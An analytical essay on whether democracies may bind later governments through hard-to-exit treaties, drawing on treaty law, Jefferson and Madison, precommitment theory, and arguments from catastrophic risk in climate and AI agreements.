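# The Democratic Legitimacy of Binding Future Governments to International Commitments

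## How a treaty binds governments that did not agree to it

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Elected governments last a few years and treaties often last for decades, so every new government inherits commitments its predecessors made. This is usually uncontroversial, but critics object when a government deliberately makes a commitment hard or costly for its successors to leave. They have made this objection to free trade agreements, investment treaties and the European Union. It has come up again with proposals for international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence, whose supporters want commitments that outlast the governments that sign them because they believe the stakes are catastrophic.

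Entrenchment is the practice of making a commitment harder for a later government to undo than it was for an earlier one to make. The law on this is fairly clear, and is the starting point for the moral question of whether a democracy may entrench commitments and the factual question of whether voters will tolerate it.

### The state as the party

The party to a treaty is the state, and the government of the day is only its agent, so the state remains bound when an election replaces the government. Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959) set out this rule for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body then drafting a code on treaties. Under his draft article, whoever governs must carry out the treaty, whether they came to power before or after it was concluded, and by whatever means, including a coup.

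He gathered reasons for the rule from older authorities. The jurist William Edward Hall thought it protected a country's freedom to govern itself. If treaties lapsed whenever a state altered its constitution, its treaty partners would try to veto the alteration and "would meddle habitually in its internal politics". In a 1935 draft convention, a group of Harvard scholars worried that a state that had tired of a treaty could escape it just by reorganising its government. John Bassett Moore suggested in 1898 that states whose rulers change periodically perhaps have a deeper interest in the rule than settled ones do. This fits democracies well, since they change their rulers on a timetable and without the rule could promise a partner little beyond the next election.

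One school dissented, including the Soviet lawyer Korovin, who argued in 1928 that a treaty expresses a particular social order and that a revolution which destroys the order also ends the treaty. Fitzmaurice thought some of the ideas behind this argument deserved serious consideration, but he sided with the Harvard scholars, who could find no precise line between an ordinary change of regime and a revolutionary one. Even Korovin's theory would not release a government that had merely won an election. Separate rules on state succession apply when the state itself disappears, as Czechoslovakia did at the end of 1992.

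### The Vienna Convention rules

The main rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. United Nations treaty data list 119 parties, and many of the rules also apply to other states because they reflect customary law, which binds states through general practice. The Convention has no article on changes of government, but it reaches Fitzmaurice's result in a different way. Only states can be parties, and under Article 42 a party may leave only on the terms of the treaty or on grounds in the Convention, which do not include a government's loss of office.

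Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This basic duty is known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 27, a state may not use its own domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a new statute, or even a new constitution, is no defence against a treaty partner.

Article 46 provides a narrow exception. A state can argue that its original consent was invalid because it broke domestic rules on who may conclude treaties, but only if the breach was obvious to any other state acting in good faith and the rule was of fundamental importance. This might help a government whose predecessor plainly lacked the power to sign, but not one that disagrees with what its predecessor signed. Under Article 45, a state can no longer make this argument if it learns of the defect and carries on as though the treaty were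 valid.

Most treaties have an exit clause, which sets out whether, when and how a party may leave. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows exit on those terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties without an exit clause. A party to such a treaty may not leave unless it shows that the negotiators meant to allow exit or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

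North Korea came up against this rule in August 1997, when it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty with no exit clause. It was protesting a resolution that a UN sub-commission had passed against it. The UN secretariat replied with a legal memorandum, printed in the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997). Its lawyers doubted that the negotiators had forgotten about exit, because a protocol from the same negotiations allows it, as does the convention on racial discrimination that the General Assembly adopted in 1965. They also considered the nature of the treaty, contrasting human rights with matters such as trade and military alliances, where a right to leave is easier to infer. They concluded that North Korea could leave only with the consent of every other party.

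The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, came to the same view that December. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 26* (1997) adds a reason beyond the drafting history: the rights belong to the people who live in the territory, and they keep them "notwithstanding change in government". Neither document has the force of a court judgment, but the committee's reason matters here because, under it, the treaty protects citizens against their own later governments as well as being a promise to foreign states.

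That leaves a new government with Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, which has strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

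Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia is probably about as good a test of the article as there will be. The two countries, both under communist rule, agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks on the Danube. By 1992 Hungary was a democracy. Its parliament authorised the government to end the treaty, and the government gave six days' notice. Among other grounds, it argued that the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration", which no longer existed, and that both countries had since become market economies. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. The judges accepted that politics had been relevant to the making of the treaty, but found that its purpose was to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation, and that the political conditions of the time were not closely enough tied to that purpose. The project's lower expected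 profits were not sufficient grounds either, and neither were advances in environmental knowledge, which the judges did not think wholly unforeseen and which the treaty left room to accommodate. The treaty had no exit clause, and the court held that Hungary's notice had no legal effect.

If the end of communism does not meet the test, a change of ruling party will not either. The case is also hard to reconcile with the view that treaties bind because voters, through their representatives, once agreed to them. Hungarians had no free vote in 1977, but the treaty still bound the government they later elected.

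### Two levels of law

A state's obligations to other states are separate from what its own courts will enforce, which varies widely between countries. *Locking in Democracy*, Ginsburg's comparative study of how constitutions treat international law, describes two traditions. Monists regard international and domestic law as one legal order, in which domestic law has to conform. Dualists regard them as two orders, so a treaty takes effect at home only through some domestic act of consent. In Britain, the standard dualist case, Parliament may pass a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, and the courts will apply the statute. In the United States, treaties are part of the supreme law of the land, but a later Act of Congress can displace them.

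A treaty override is a domestic law that breaches a treaty that continues to bind the state internationally. Canada's parliament passed one in June 2018, when it legalised cannabis for recreational use. Canada remained a party to the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, objected at once, and its *International Narcotics Control Board expresses deep concern about the legalization of cannabis* (2018) calls the law a violation of the Convention. The Canadian government had to acknowledge the conflict, but the law took effect. Five years later, INCB (2023) was still warning that such legalisation contravenes the Convention.

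Governments in this position sometimes tell their treaty partners that the legislature was responsible and they had no power to stop it. Fitzmaurice thought this might well be true domestically but was irrelevant in international law, which treats the state as one entity responsible for all its organs. The other parties keep their remedies, which for a serious breach can include suspending the treaty. So a parliament often has more freedom to depart from a treaty than the Vienna rules alone would suggest, but using it breaks international law. National courts disagree about whether a constitution should allow a parliament even that much freedom.

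### Ways to tie a successor's hands

A government that wants its commitment to last can choose among several devices. The table runs roughly from weak to strong.

| Means | Effect on a later government | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | It must wait before its exit takes effect | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: three months |
| Minimum term | It cannot even give notice in the early years | Paris Agreement on climate change: three years, then a year's notice |
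| Exit payment | It must pay the other parties if it leaves | Britain's financial settlement with the European Union |
| Survival clause | Some duties stay in force for years after exit | Energy Charter Treaty: twenty years for existing investments |
| Constitutional rank | It cannot legislate against the treaty by ordinary majority | The Netherlands, where treaties override conflicting statutes |
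| No exit clause at all | It may have no lawful way out without the other parties' consent | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |

The order is only approximate. A large enough exit payment could deter a government more than a short survival clause, and three months' notice hardly counts as entrenchment. Modest provisions can also have a large effect in combination. The Paris Agreement came into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the American presidency on a promise to leave it. Its minimum term and notice period together kept the United States in until 4 November 2020, when Trump's term was nearly over. He had stood for re-election the day before and lost, and his successor rejoined within months. A government elected during a notice period can also cancel the exit, since Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any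 time before it takes effect.

Constitutional rank differs in kind from the rest of the list because it operates inside the country. The exit clause is unchanged, but a government can no longer do as Canada did and legislate against the treaty while remaining in it. The Dutch constitution goes a long way in this direction. Ginsburg reads it as placing treaties above the constitution itself, though he also cites a scholar who found Dutch courts reluctant to go that far. The Dutch parliament can approve a treaty that conflicts with the constitution only by a two-thirds vote. This requirement applies when the country enters the commitment, which partly answers the complaint that entrenchment lets a bare majority bind everyone who comes after it.

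### Two senses of legitimacy

People who call a treaty illegitimate may mean that it lacks normative legitimacy or that it lacks perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is a commitment's rightful claim to bind, whatever anyone thinks of it, and perceived legitimacy is the acceptance of that claim by the people it binds. Moral argument bears on the first, while surveys, votes and protests are evidence about the second.

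The cannabis rules in the 1961 Convention show why a treaty's perceived legitimacy does not settle whether it rightly binds later governments. If most people in a country think the Convention should bind them, it has perceived legitimacy there. A critic can still argue that reasonable majorities differ on drug policy, so no government should have put it beyond its successors' reach, even if the public is content. If most voters later stop accepting that the Convention binds them, it loses its perceived legitimacy. A defender can still argue that other states have relied on the treaty and that the country was always free to use the exit clause, so the duty rightly stands until the country withdraws.

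### The objection and the reply

Critics object that democracy means voters can change the law by changing the government, and that a treaty that survives every election takes that power from them on the subjects it covers. They also predict that voters who find they cannot change a policy will turn against the treaty itself. The result would be backlash, which is organised opposition that goes beyond disagreement with a single policy and aims to leave, break or dismantle the commitment.

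Defenders reply that entrenchment can be a form of precommitment, in which a people deliberately limits its later choices to guard against a failure it can foresee or to make a promise credible. Ginsburg argues that international law suits this purpose because it can put a policy beyond the control of any domestic actor, and that it is especially useful to new democracies, which have yet to earn trust at home or abroad. On this view, a government that could promise nothing past the next election would leave its voters with less power, because other states would give little in return for its promises.

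## The moral argument over binding later voters

The claim that one set of voters has no right to bind the next is older than modern treaty law. Thomas Jefferson made it in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, and Madison replied five months later. Their letters contain most of the arguments now made about entrenchment, although neither man was writing about treaties.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

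In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson began with property, taking it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Each generation may use it and live off it but has no power over it after death. A dead man's land goes back to society, and any duty his heirs have to pay his debts exists only because their society found that rule convenient. But when a whole generation dies, no higher authority exists that could pass its debts on to the next. He concluded that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another.

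Jefferson then had to say when a generation ends. He first imagined people who all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real populations turn over daily, so he looked instead for the point at which most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at 23,994 deaths. A society with that many births a year, and those lifespans, would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and held that no nation could validly contract a debt for longer.

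Jefferson's main target was public borrowing, which he thought made wars too easy to start. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from the bankers of Genoa, squandered the money and left its successors to pay interest for ever. The successors, he wrote, would owe nothing. Because the lenders are foreign, the argument covers promises to foreigners as well as domestic laws. He also extended it to every constitution and law, all of which would lapse after nineteen years.

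The figure depends on eighteenth-century mortality. For a rich country today, the same method would give roughly thirty years or more, which is longer than most of the binding periods that governments write into treaties. A bigger problem with applying the argument to entrenchment is that Jefferson was protecting people who had been children or unborn when the decision was made. A government elected four years after its predecessor signed a treaty answers to almost the same voters, so if they object, they need a different argument.

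The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that majority rule presupposes a minority with a real chance of becoming the majority. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explained why this matters to the losers. In his view, a vote is a pause in a continuing argument, and the outvoted accept the result on condition that they may later win people over and revise it. If that is right, a commitment can wrong the losing side from its first day by removing their chance to revise it, however many of the original voters are still alive.

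Jefferson also argued that the power to repeal a law does not leave later voters as free as they would be if the law had expired, because the will of the majority never prevails without impediment. Representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and every proposal has to get past checks. His argument applies directly to treaties with an exit clause. A new government can use the clause only if it has the time, the votes and the courage, so a treaty that continues until a government leaves it is more likely to stay in force than one that ends unless governments renew it.

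### Madison's reply

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, called the idea a great one but argued against most of it. His objections to expiring constitutions and ordinary laws were mainly practical. A government that lapsed every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave a period without government. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over whether to revive them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

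Madison put laws with stipulations that a legislature cannot revoke at will in a separate class. Treaties fit best in this class, though his own examples are debts. He thought Jefferson was wrong about such laws in theory as well as in practice. He argued that the living have a title to the earth only in its natural state, and that those who enjoy the improvements made by the dead take on an obligation in return. A debt incurred to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, and he suggested that the existing debt of the United States had been incurred principally for posterity. His test was that the debts passed to the living should not exceed the value of what the dead had provided for them. He admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would meet this test.

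The same test can be applied to treaties. If later voters inherit duties under a treaty but the other state also keeps meeting its own obligations, they may well benefit overall. They are more likely to lose overall if their duties last well beyond the cooperation. The test's weakness is that somebody has to weigh the benefits against the burdens, and voters who disagree about a policy will usually disagree about what it was worth to them.

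Madison also relied on tacit assent, which he thought one could infer wherever no one expressly dissents. He pointed out that majority rule depends on it too. In his view, no natural law lets fifty-one people bind forty-nine. The majority's authority comes from an earlier compact, which in theory must have been unanimous, and people born later never signed it, so they can only have assented tacitly. A newly elected government that claims it cannot inherit any obligations therefore has trouble explaining its own authority.

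I think this is a good answer to the broadest form of the objection, but it does not work for the strictest kinds of treaty.

Silence is evidence of assent only if objecting could have had some effect. Voters who can leave a treaty with a year's notice, and keep electing governments that stay in, have arguably accepted it. If a treaty allows no lawful exit, their silence is very weak evidence of assent. The argument from tacit assent therefore supports including exit clauses, and Jefferson's remarks about repeal support keeping them easy to use. Jefferson and Madison were closer than their exchange suggests, since Madison ended by wishing that the United States would adopt Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens.

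### Ulysses and his crew

Defenders of precommitment argue that a well-chosen constraint gives later voters what they would want on reflection. Their model is Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the story of Ulysses a standard reference in political theory. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he describes people binding themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time-inconsistency, the tendency to drop a plan when the moment comes to carry it out. They remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. Treaty drafters use the first three methods when they omit an exit clause, charge for exit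 or require a notice period.

In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, János Kis (2009) explains why being tied to the mast does not make Ulysses less free. In Kis's model, Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and knows that he will not be lucid later, so the order expresses his real will. He also stays in charge throughout, because the crew follow a precise instruction and use no judgment of their own.

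Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how a constitution ratified two centuries ago could be compatible with the consent of the governed. His answer, as Kis reports it, is that people cannot decide anything together without a settled procedure, and they cannot use that procedure if every vote reopens the question of how to vote. By fixing the procedure, the founders give later generations a power to act that they would otherwise lack. This argument does not depend on anyone becoming irrational.

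Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher and the best-known critic of this argument, replied in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998) and related work. According to Kis, Waldron thinks Holmes has described something other than precommitment, because settling a voting procedure leaves the outcome open, while Ulysses ties himself up to prevent one particular outcome. Holmes's argument is strong where a treaty protects elections or free speech, and much weaker where it fixes a tariff, because a democracy can work well with the tariff undecided.

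Waldron's main objection is that a society, unlike Ulysses, is not one person. Ulysses is plainly a better judge sober than enchanted, but when a later majority disagrees with an earlier one, only the distribution of opinion has changed, and nothing marks the earlier opinion as the community's true will. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, points out that the claim is partly moral, because Waldron means that reasonable people disagree on all these matters, not merely that people disagree. Waldron adds that judges who interpret abstract principles are unlike a crew following a precise order. Panics pass, and a delaying procedure would deal with them while leaving majority rule intact. By that reasoning, a short notice period is easy to defend, but a twenty-year survival clause is not, at least as protection against panic.

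Kis answers that the objection would also apply to parliaments, since their members are a small minority who act on their own judgment. Rousseau concluded that peoples who let such members legislate were in servitude, but Waldron does not want to follow him. Kis therefore bases the case for accepting a binding procedure on its reliability, which does not depend on one side being irrational. People who disagree about policies may still agree that one way of deciding is more likely to get things right than another.

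Kis makes this argument using Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a better than even chance of choosing the correct one of two options, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is correct approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. Kis doubts that voters would be right this often if everything were decided by referendum. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, so has little reason to study the question, and poorly informed voters can all err in the same direction. Representatives have staff and time to study it, and their votes are more likely to affect the result. A people could therefore bind itself to representative government without treating the public as irrational.

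Kis's argument works for procedures, and it would support an international court if one could show that the court was more reliable than the alternatives on the questions it decides. It gives little support to a treaty that fixes a policy, because one would have to show that the government that signed the treaty had decided more reliably than its successors would.

Elster goes further in a later reconsideration, where he says that he had taken the comparison too seriously and that treating a collective as one large individual can be very misleading. In *Ulysses Unbound* he credits a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors want to tie other people's hands, never their own. He finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Pelc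 (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates are supposed to know which Ulysses to trust. Voters have the same problem when an outgoing government and an incoming one both claim to speak for the nation's long-term interest.

Rothwell (2025) argues in *Ulysses Rebound* that both camps wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, Seip's remark is a weaker objection, but someone still has to explain why other people may impose the commitment. Versteeg and Zackin use data from democratic constitutions to dispute the common assumption that entrenching broad principles is a central purpose of a constitution.

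### Whether a legislature may bind its successors

American lawyers have had a more technical version of this dispute over ordinary statutes. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) proposed scrapping the traditional rule that no legislature may bind a later one.

Posner and Vermeule give the example of a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by making the requirement cover itself, so entrenchment is at least possible. To show that it is also acceptable, Posner and Vermeule compare the statute with one that replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles must then pay to repave them. Both laws obstruct that majority, and nobody thinks the gravel law is undemocratic.

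Posner and Vermeule also see benefits in entrenchment. Lenders may charge a government less interest if no later government can repudiate the debt by a simple majority. It can leave successors freer than the alternatives would. For example, a government that wants to convince an adversary of its resolve might either entrench a large military budget or station troops abroad, where they would be politically difficult to withdraw, and its successors might prefer to inherit the budget. Some fear that a temporary majority would entrench something terrible, but Posner and Vermeule reply that such a majority could already abolish the army or give away the treasury.

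John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport are Posner and Vermeule's most persistent opponents. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their argument that an entrenched statute works as a constitutional restraint, which Congress may create only through the amendment procedure. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute cannot change the constitution and that an amendment could still overturn the statute. That reply may be sufficient on American law, but it does not settle whether entrenching statutes is a good practice.

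*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky 2003) also replies to Posner and Vermeule. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, counts Roberts and Chemerinsky among the scholars who see a difference in kind between binding a later majority and making its work harder. Michael Klarman, another critic, explained that difference in a passage that Posner and Vermeule quote. In his view, today's majority may govern the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future, but it may not seek more control over the future than it needs to govern the present.

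Klarman's test is more convincing than the gravel example. The gravel example shows that affecting the future cannot be the whole complaint, since every law does that, but it does not show that a government may restrict its successors for the sake of restricting them. Posner and Vermeule reply that entrenchment has benefits of its own, but their best example, cheaper credit, passes Klarman's test, because the present majority gets the loan on good terms only if the lender expects later governments to pay. By contrast, a majority can enact most domestic policies today, such as a ban on bicycles, without any control over what happens in ten years.

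In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue for a strong presumption against entrenching a measure unless it passed by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. Requiring a supermajority at the start should improve the measure, and it stops a bare majority from entrenching its own preferences. By this test, the two-thirds vote that the Dutch constitution requires for some treaties counts in their favour. A treaty that a parliament approves by one vote, and that no later parliament can lawfully leave, fails badly.

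Doran distinguishes hard entrenchment, which strictly binds a later majority, from soft entrenchment, which only impedes it. He thinks Congress is practically incapable of hard entrenchment because each Congress judges the validity of its own acts. In 2011, Congress capped its discretionary spending for ten years, but later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Soft entrenchment is widespread, which raises Levinson and Sachs's question of when an obstacle to change stops being ordinary politics and becomes a democratic defect.

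Treaties are harder to undo than anything Congress can do alone because, as Posner and Vermeule note, ordinary legislation cannot cancel the international obligation. They give the European Community as an example, since one government's decision to join entrenches policies to which later governments may object. They do not think this is objectionable in itself, for the same reasons they accept entrenchment by statute.

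The objection to binding later voters survives these exchanges only in part. Jefferson's claim that obligations die with a generation fails, because Madison is right that people inherit benefits along with burdens, and that majority rule is itself inherited. But the demand that later voters have a usable way to reverse a commitment still stands, because none of the replies shows why an outvoted party should accept permanent defeat on a question about which reasonable people differ. The Ulysses argument for binding works only when a people guards against a failing that most of it recognises, or protects the procedures by which it decides. The argument from credible promises applies more widely, but it requires someone to whom the promise is made.

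### When another state relies on the promise

adambrown.info's *Holmes*, a set of reading notes on Holmes's chapter, records his contrast between a promise exchanged by two parties and a constitution, which binds its makers and also people who never consented. A treaty also binds people who never consented, but unlike a constitution, it is a promise to an outside party that may have given something up in return. Ulysses is the main person with a right to complain if he changes his mind, but when a state changes its mind about a treaty, its partner has a complaint too, and the partner's voters have no say in the election that produced the change.

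Jefferson faced such a case four years after his letter. The United States had signed treaties with the French monarchy in 1778, one of which guaranteed France's islands in the West Indies. By April 1793 France was a republic at war, and President Washington asked his cabinet whether America could renounce or suspend the treaties. Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, argued that it could, because nobody knew what sort of government France would have or how dangerous an alliance with it might become.

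Jefferson argued in *Opinion on the Treaties with France* that a change of government does not release a nation from its treaties. He reasoned that a people may replace or reorganise its agents as it likes, but what those agents do under its authority remains the people's own act. The treaties were therefore between the United States and France, not with "Louis Capet", as he called the deposed king. Both nations had since changed their form of government, and both were still bound. He thought nations had the same moral duty to keep their promises to one another as individuals do. The Swiss jurist Vattel had written that a state could renounce an alliance if a change of government in its ally made the alliance useless, dangerous or disagreeable. Jefferson rejected this for alliances that had become merely useless or disagreeable.

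Jefferson allowed a nation to withhold performance of a treaty if the danger of performing it was great, inevitable and imminent. The mere possibility of danger was not enough, because every contract carries that risk and none would then be valid. The nation could withhold only the part of the treaty that threatened it, and its partner could decide whether to treat the rest as void. It also owed compensation where the case allowed. If America stayed out of the war, for example, one could estimate what its help would have been worth. Each nation had to judge the danger for itself, though Jefferson expected it to answer to its conscience and to world opinion. He added that a nation could acknowledge the treaties now and still refuse to perform them later if performance became ruinous.

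This goes further than the modern rule on changed circumstances in one respect, since a state could invoke the danger without showing that anything fundamental had changed since it signed. Supporters of AI agreements, by contrast, cite catastrophe as a reason to keep governments in them.

Jefferson's 1793 opinion is hard to reconcile with his 1789 letter. The letter held that French taxpayers owed nothing to their grandparents' lenders in Genoa, while the opinion held that Americans still had to honor their treaties with France after its government changed. The two do not strictly conflict, because the treaties were only fifteen years old, four years short of the nineteen-year limit Jefferson had calculated. But in 1789 he treated each generation as a separate nation, and in 1793 he treated the nation as one body that outlives its governments, so he would have had to choose between these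 views once the treaties passed that limit.

The later view is the better one for treaties, because without it a partner could never count on much. But reliance cannot justify everything that a government signs. Jefferson argued in 1789 that people who had paid for perpetual privileges had bought, in good faith, something the seller had no right to sell. A treaty partner is in a similar position if it extracts a permanent commitment from a government that will be gone in three years. It knows how democracies work and can read the exit clause. If the clause allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, the partner can reasonably rely on getting that notice.

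The law on government contracts suggests how far reliance should be protected. Posner and Vermeule describe a rule under which a later legislature that does not want to perform a contract must pay damages. The legislature can still change policy, and the other party does not bear the cost. The third of Jefferson's limits on release from a treaty has much the same effect. On this basis, it is easy to defend an exit payment that covers what the partners lose. But if they would lose two billion euros and the treaty sets the exit payment at ten billion, the extra eight billion protects nobody's reliance and serves only to deter a later government from leaving.

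People who rely on a commitment can also have a strong moral claim but no legal protection. Posner and Vermeule cite a treaty between the United States and a Native American tribe that could be repealed only with the consent of three-quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress passed a statute that violated the treaty, and in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to strike the statute down, calling the matter a political question. The later majority got its way, and it is hard to see that as a gain for democracy.

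Democratic theory gives a further reason to take the partner's claim seriously. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, argues that requiring the consent of democratic states is a way to give their peoples an equal voice when they reasonably disagree, provided, among other conditions, that the consent is free, fair and informed. On this view, a treaty between two democracies expresses the decisions of two peoples, and a new government speaks for only one of them. That supports a duty to negotiate, give notice and compensate. It does not obviously support holding a people to its consent indefinitely, because an equal voice has little value to a people that can use it only once.

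### Tying one's own hands and tying an opponent's

Even where a partner relies on a promise, it matters why the government made it. The economist Dani Rodrik distinguished two cases in a 2016 blog post, *More on the Political Trilemma of the Global Economy*, which niepelt.ch's *Good and Bad International Commitments* quotes at length. In the first, a government wants free trade or a balanced budget but knows that it will give in to pressure, so it commits itself abroad and can then tell lobbyists, "sorry, the WTO or the IMF will not let me do it". Rodrik approves of this. In the second, a government uses the commitment to bind its political opponents, now or in future. He considers this much less democratically legitimate, because the later government may have better ideas and the commitment favours one set of interests over another.

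Rodrik was answering the journalist Martin Sandbu, who had argued that a country exercises self-determination when it negotiates rules with other countries. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, in which the economist Brad DeLong sides mostly with Sandbu, reproduces more of the exchange. Rodrik replied that an elected government's acceptance of a rule isn't enough to make it democratically legitimate, and that parliaments often vote trade agreements up or down with little discussion. DeLong thought this reply was too abstract. He argued that a partner's commitment opens some opportunities and a country's own commitment closes others, and that these have to be weighed case by case.

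Rodrik's good category also has a problem. It assumes that the government's original plan was right and that whatever later diverts the government from it is mere pressure. Some of that pressure will come from lobbyists, but some may come from voters who have changed their minds. The category relies on the Ulysses model, so Waldron's objection to that model applies here too.

Canada's free trade agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 1989, bound both the government that signed it and that government's opponents. Brian Mulroney's Conservatives agreed to phase out tariffs over ten years, which gave them and every later government a reason to refuse manufacturers who wanted protection. The agreement's energy chapter also stopped Canada from taxing oil and gas exports unless it taxed domestic sales in the same way. The previous Liberal government had kept energy cheaper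 at home than abroad under its National Energy Program of 1980. The Conservatives had already dismantled that programme and were unlikely to revive it, so the energy chapter mostly constrained the Liberals.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the signing government would still have wanted the provision if it had expected to win every future election. Canada's government plausibly would still have wanted the tariff cuts, but on domestic political grounds it probably would not have wanted the energy chapter. However, the United States wanted secure energy supplies, and the chapter was part of what Canada gave in exchange for access to the American market. The provision that is hardest to justify under Rodrik's distinction was therefore also one on which another state relied, and the distinction alone does not settle which consideration should prevail.

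The exit clause is a stronger defence, because either country could leave on six months' notice. The Conservatives had won the 1988 election, which was largely about the agreement, with 43 per cent of the vote. The two main parties opposing it together took just over half, so their voters had good reason to feel bound by a minority. But when the Liberals returned to office in 1993, they could have left the agreement and instead brought the wider North American agreement into force. The energy chapter would have been much harder to defend if neither country could have left for twenty years.

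Rodrik has since proposed a test that does not depend on motives. In *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement* (2021), he holds that the standard cases for global rules are global commons, such as the climate, and beggar-thy-neighbour policies, by which a country gains at the expense of others. He thinks most current disputes about the world economy involve neither. On this test, a government may sometimes be justified in binding its opponents if their policies would harm people in other countries, who cannot vote them out. A policy of cheap energy for Canadians would probably not justify doing so. The legal scholar Jakob Hohnerlein draws a related distinction between kinds of treaty.

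## Whether catastrophic risk justifies binding later voters

Later voters need a usable way out of a treaty so that they can correct their predecessors' mistakes. But supporters of strict agreements on climate change and AI argue that a democracy is justified in making a restriction hard to undo if lifting it could lead to a catastrophe that no later election could reverse.

### The argument from irreversible harm

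The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are permanent, or last so long that no later government could repair them.
2. One government's exit from an agreement could cause such a harm, or make it much more likely.
3. Inaction also binds later voters, and more tightly than a treaty does, because they can renegotiate a treaty but cannot reverse the harm.
4. A government may therefore entrench a restriction that guards against the harm, provided that the restriction keeps later voters' choices open.

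The American legal scholar Richard Lazarus argued in a 2009 article, which he revisited in *The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump* (2020), that climate law should be hard to weaken, though not impossible, and easy to strengthen. He had expected Congress to pass a major climate law and feared that its opponents would then take it apart. He proposed that regulators serve long, staggered terms and draw their budget from fees instead of annual votes in Congress. If they failed to act, strict emission limits would take effect automatically. He answered the charge that this was undemocratic by arguing that a failure to act on climate change threatened later generations' freedom more than a law that was hard to repeal did.

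Congress had still not passed the law in 2020, and Lazarus admitted that he had underestimated the opposition. He had assumed that a majority would be willing to bind itself, but no such majority existed, so there was no law to entrench.

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, argue that climate policy offers no second chance, because at some point the damage becomes too great to stop or reverse. In ordinary politics the losers can try again, as American supporters of universal health care did after they failed in 1993. Levin and colleagues also think that voters and governments discount the future irrationally, like smokers who know the danger and smoke anyway. They look for policies that would "constrain our future selves", much as a smoker who wants to stop might pay someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday.

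Waldron's objection that a society is not one person applies to the smoker analogy as well as to the Ulysses one. Lazarus's reply does not depend on comparing a society to one person. Later voters can be perfectly rational and still have fewer options because of something their predecessors failed to prevent. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly about emissions in 2021. The claim that inaction also binds later voters is therefore the most secure part of the argument.

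The claim about exit is less certain, and it depends on the type of risk. Warming results from the world's total emissions over many decades, so one country's four-year absence from a climate treaty adds little unless the country is very large or others follow it. A single exit may matter more for AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must cover every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that another developer would probably catch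 up within a couple of years. If these estimates are right, an American or Chinese exit could end the protection for everyone. A country with few data centres could leave with much less effect, unless developers moved there. The argument therefore applies mostly to a few powerful states, which are also the hardest to hold to an agreement.

The proviso in the conclusion also excludes some commitments. The argument does not support entrenching a joint AI project that builds more powerful systems, because building them takes away the option of a world without them. A ban on training such systems, by contrast, leaves a later government free to build them.

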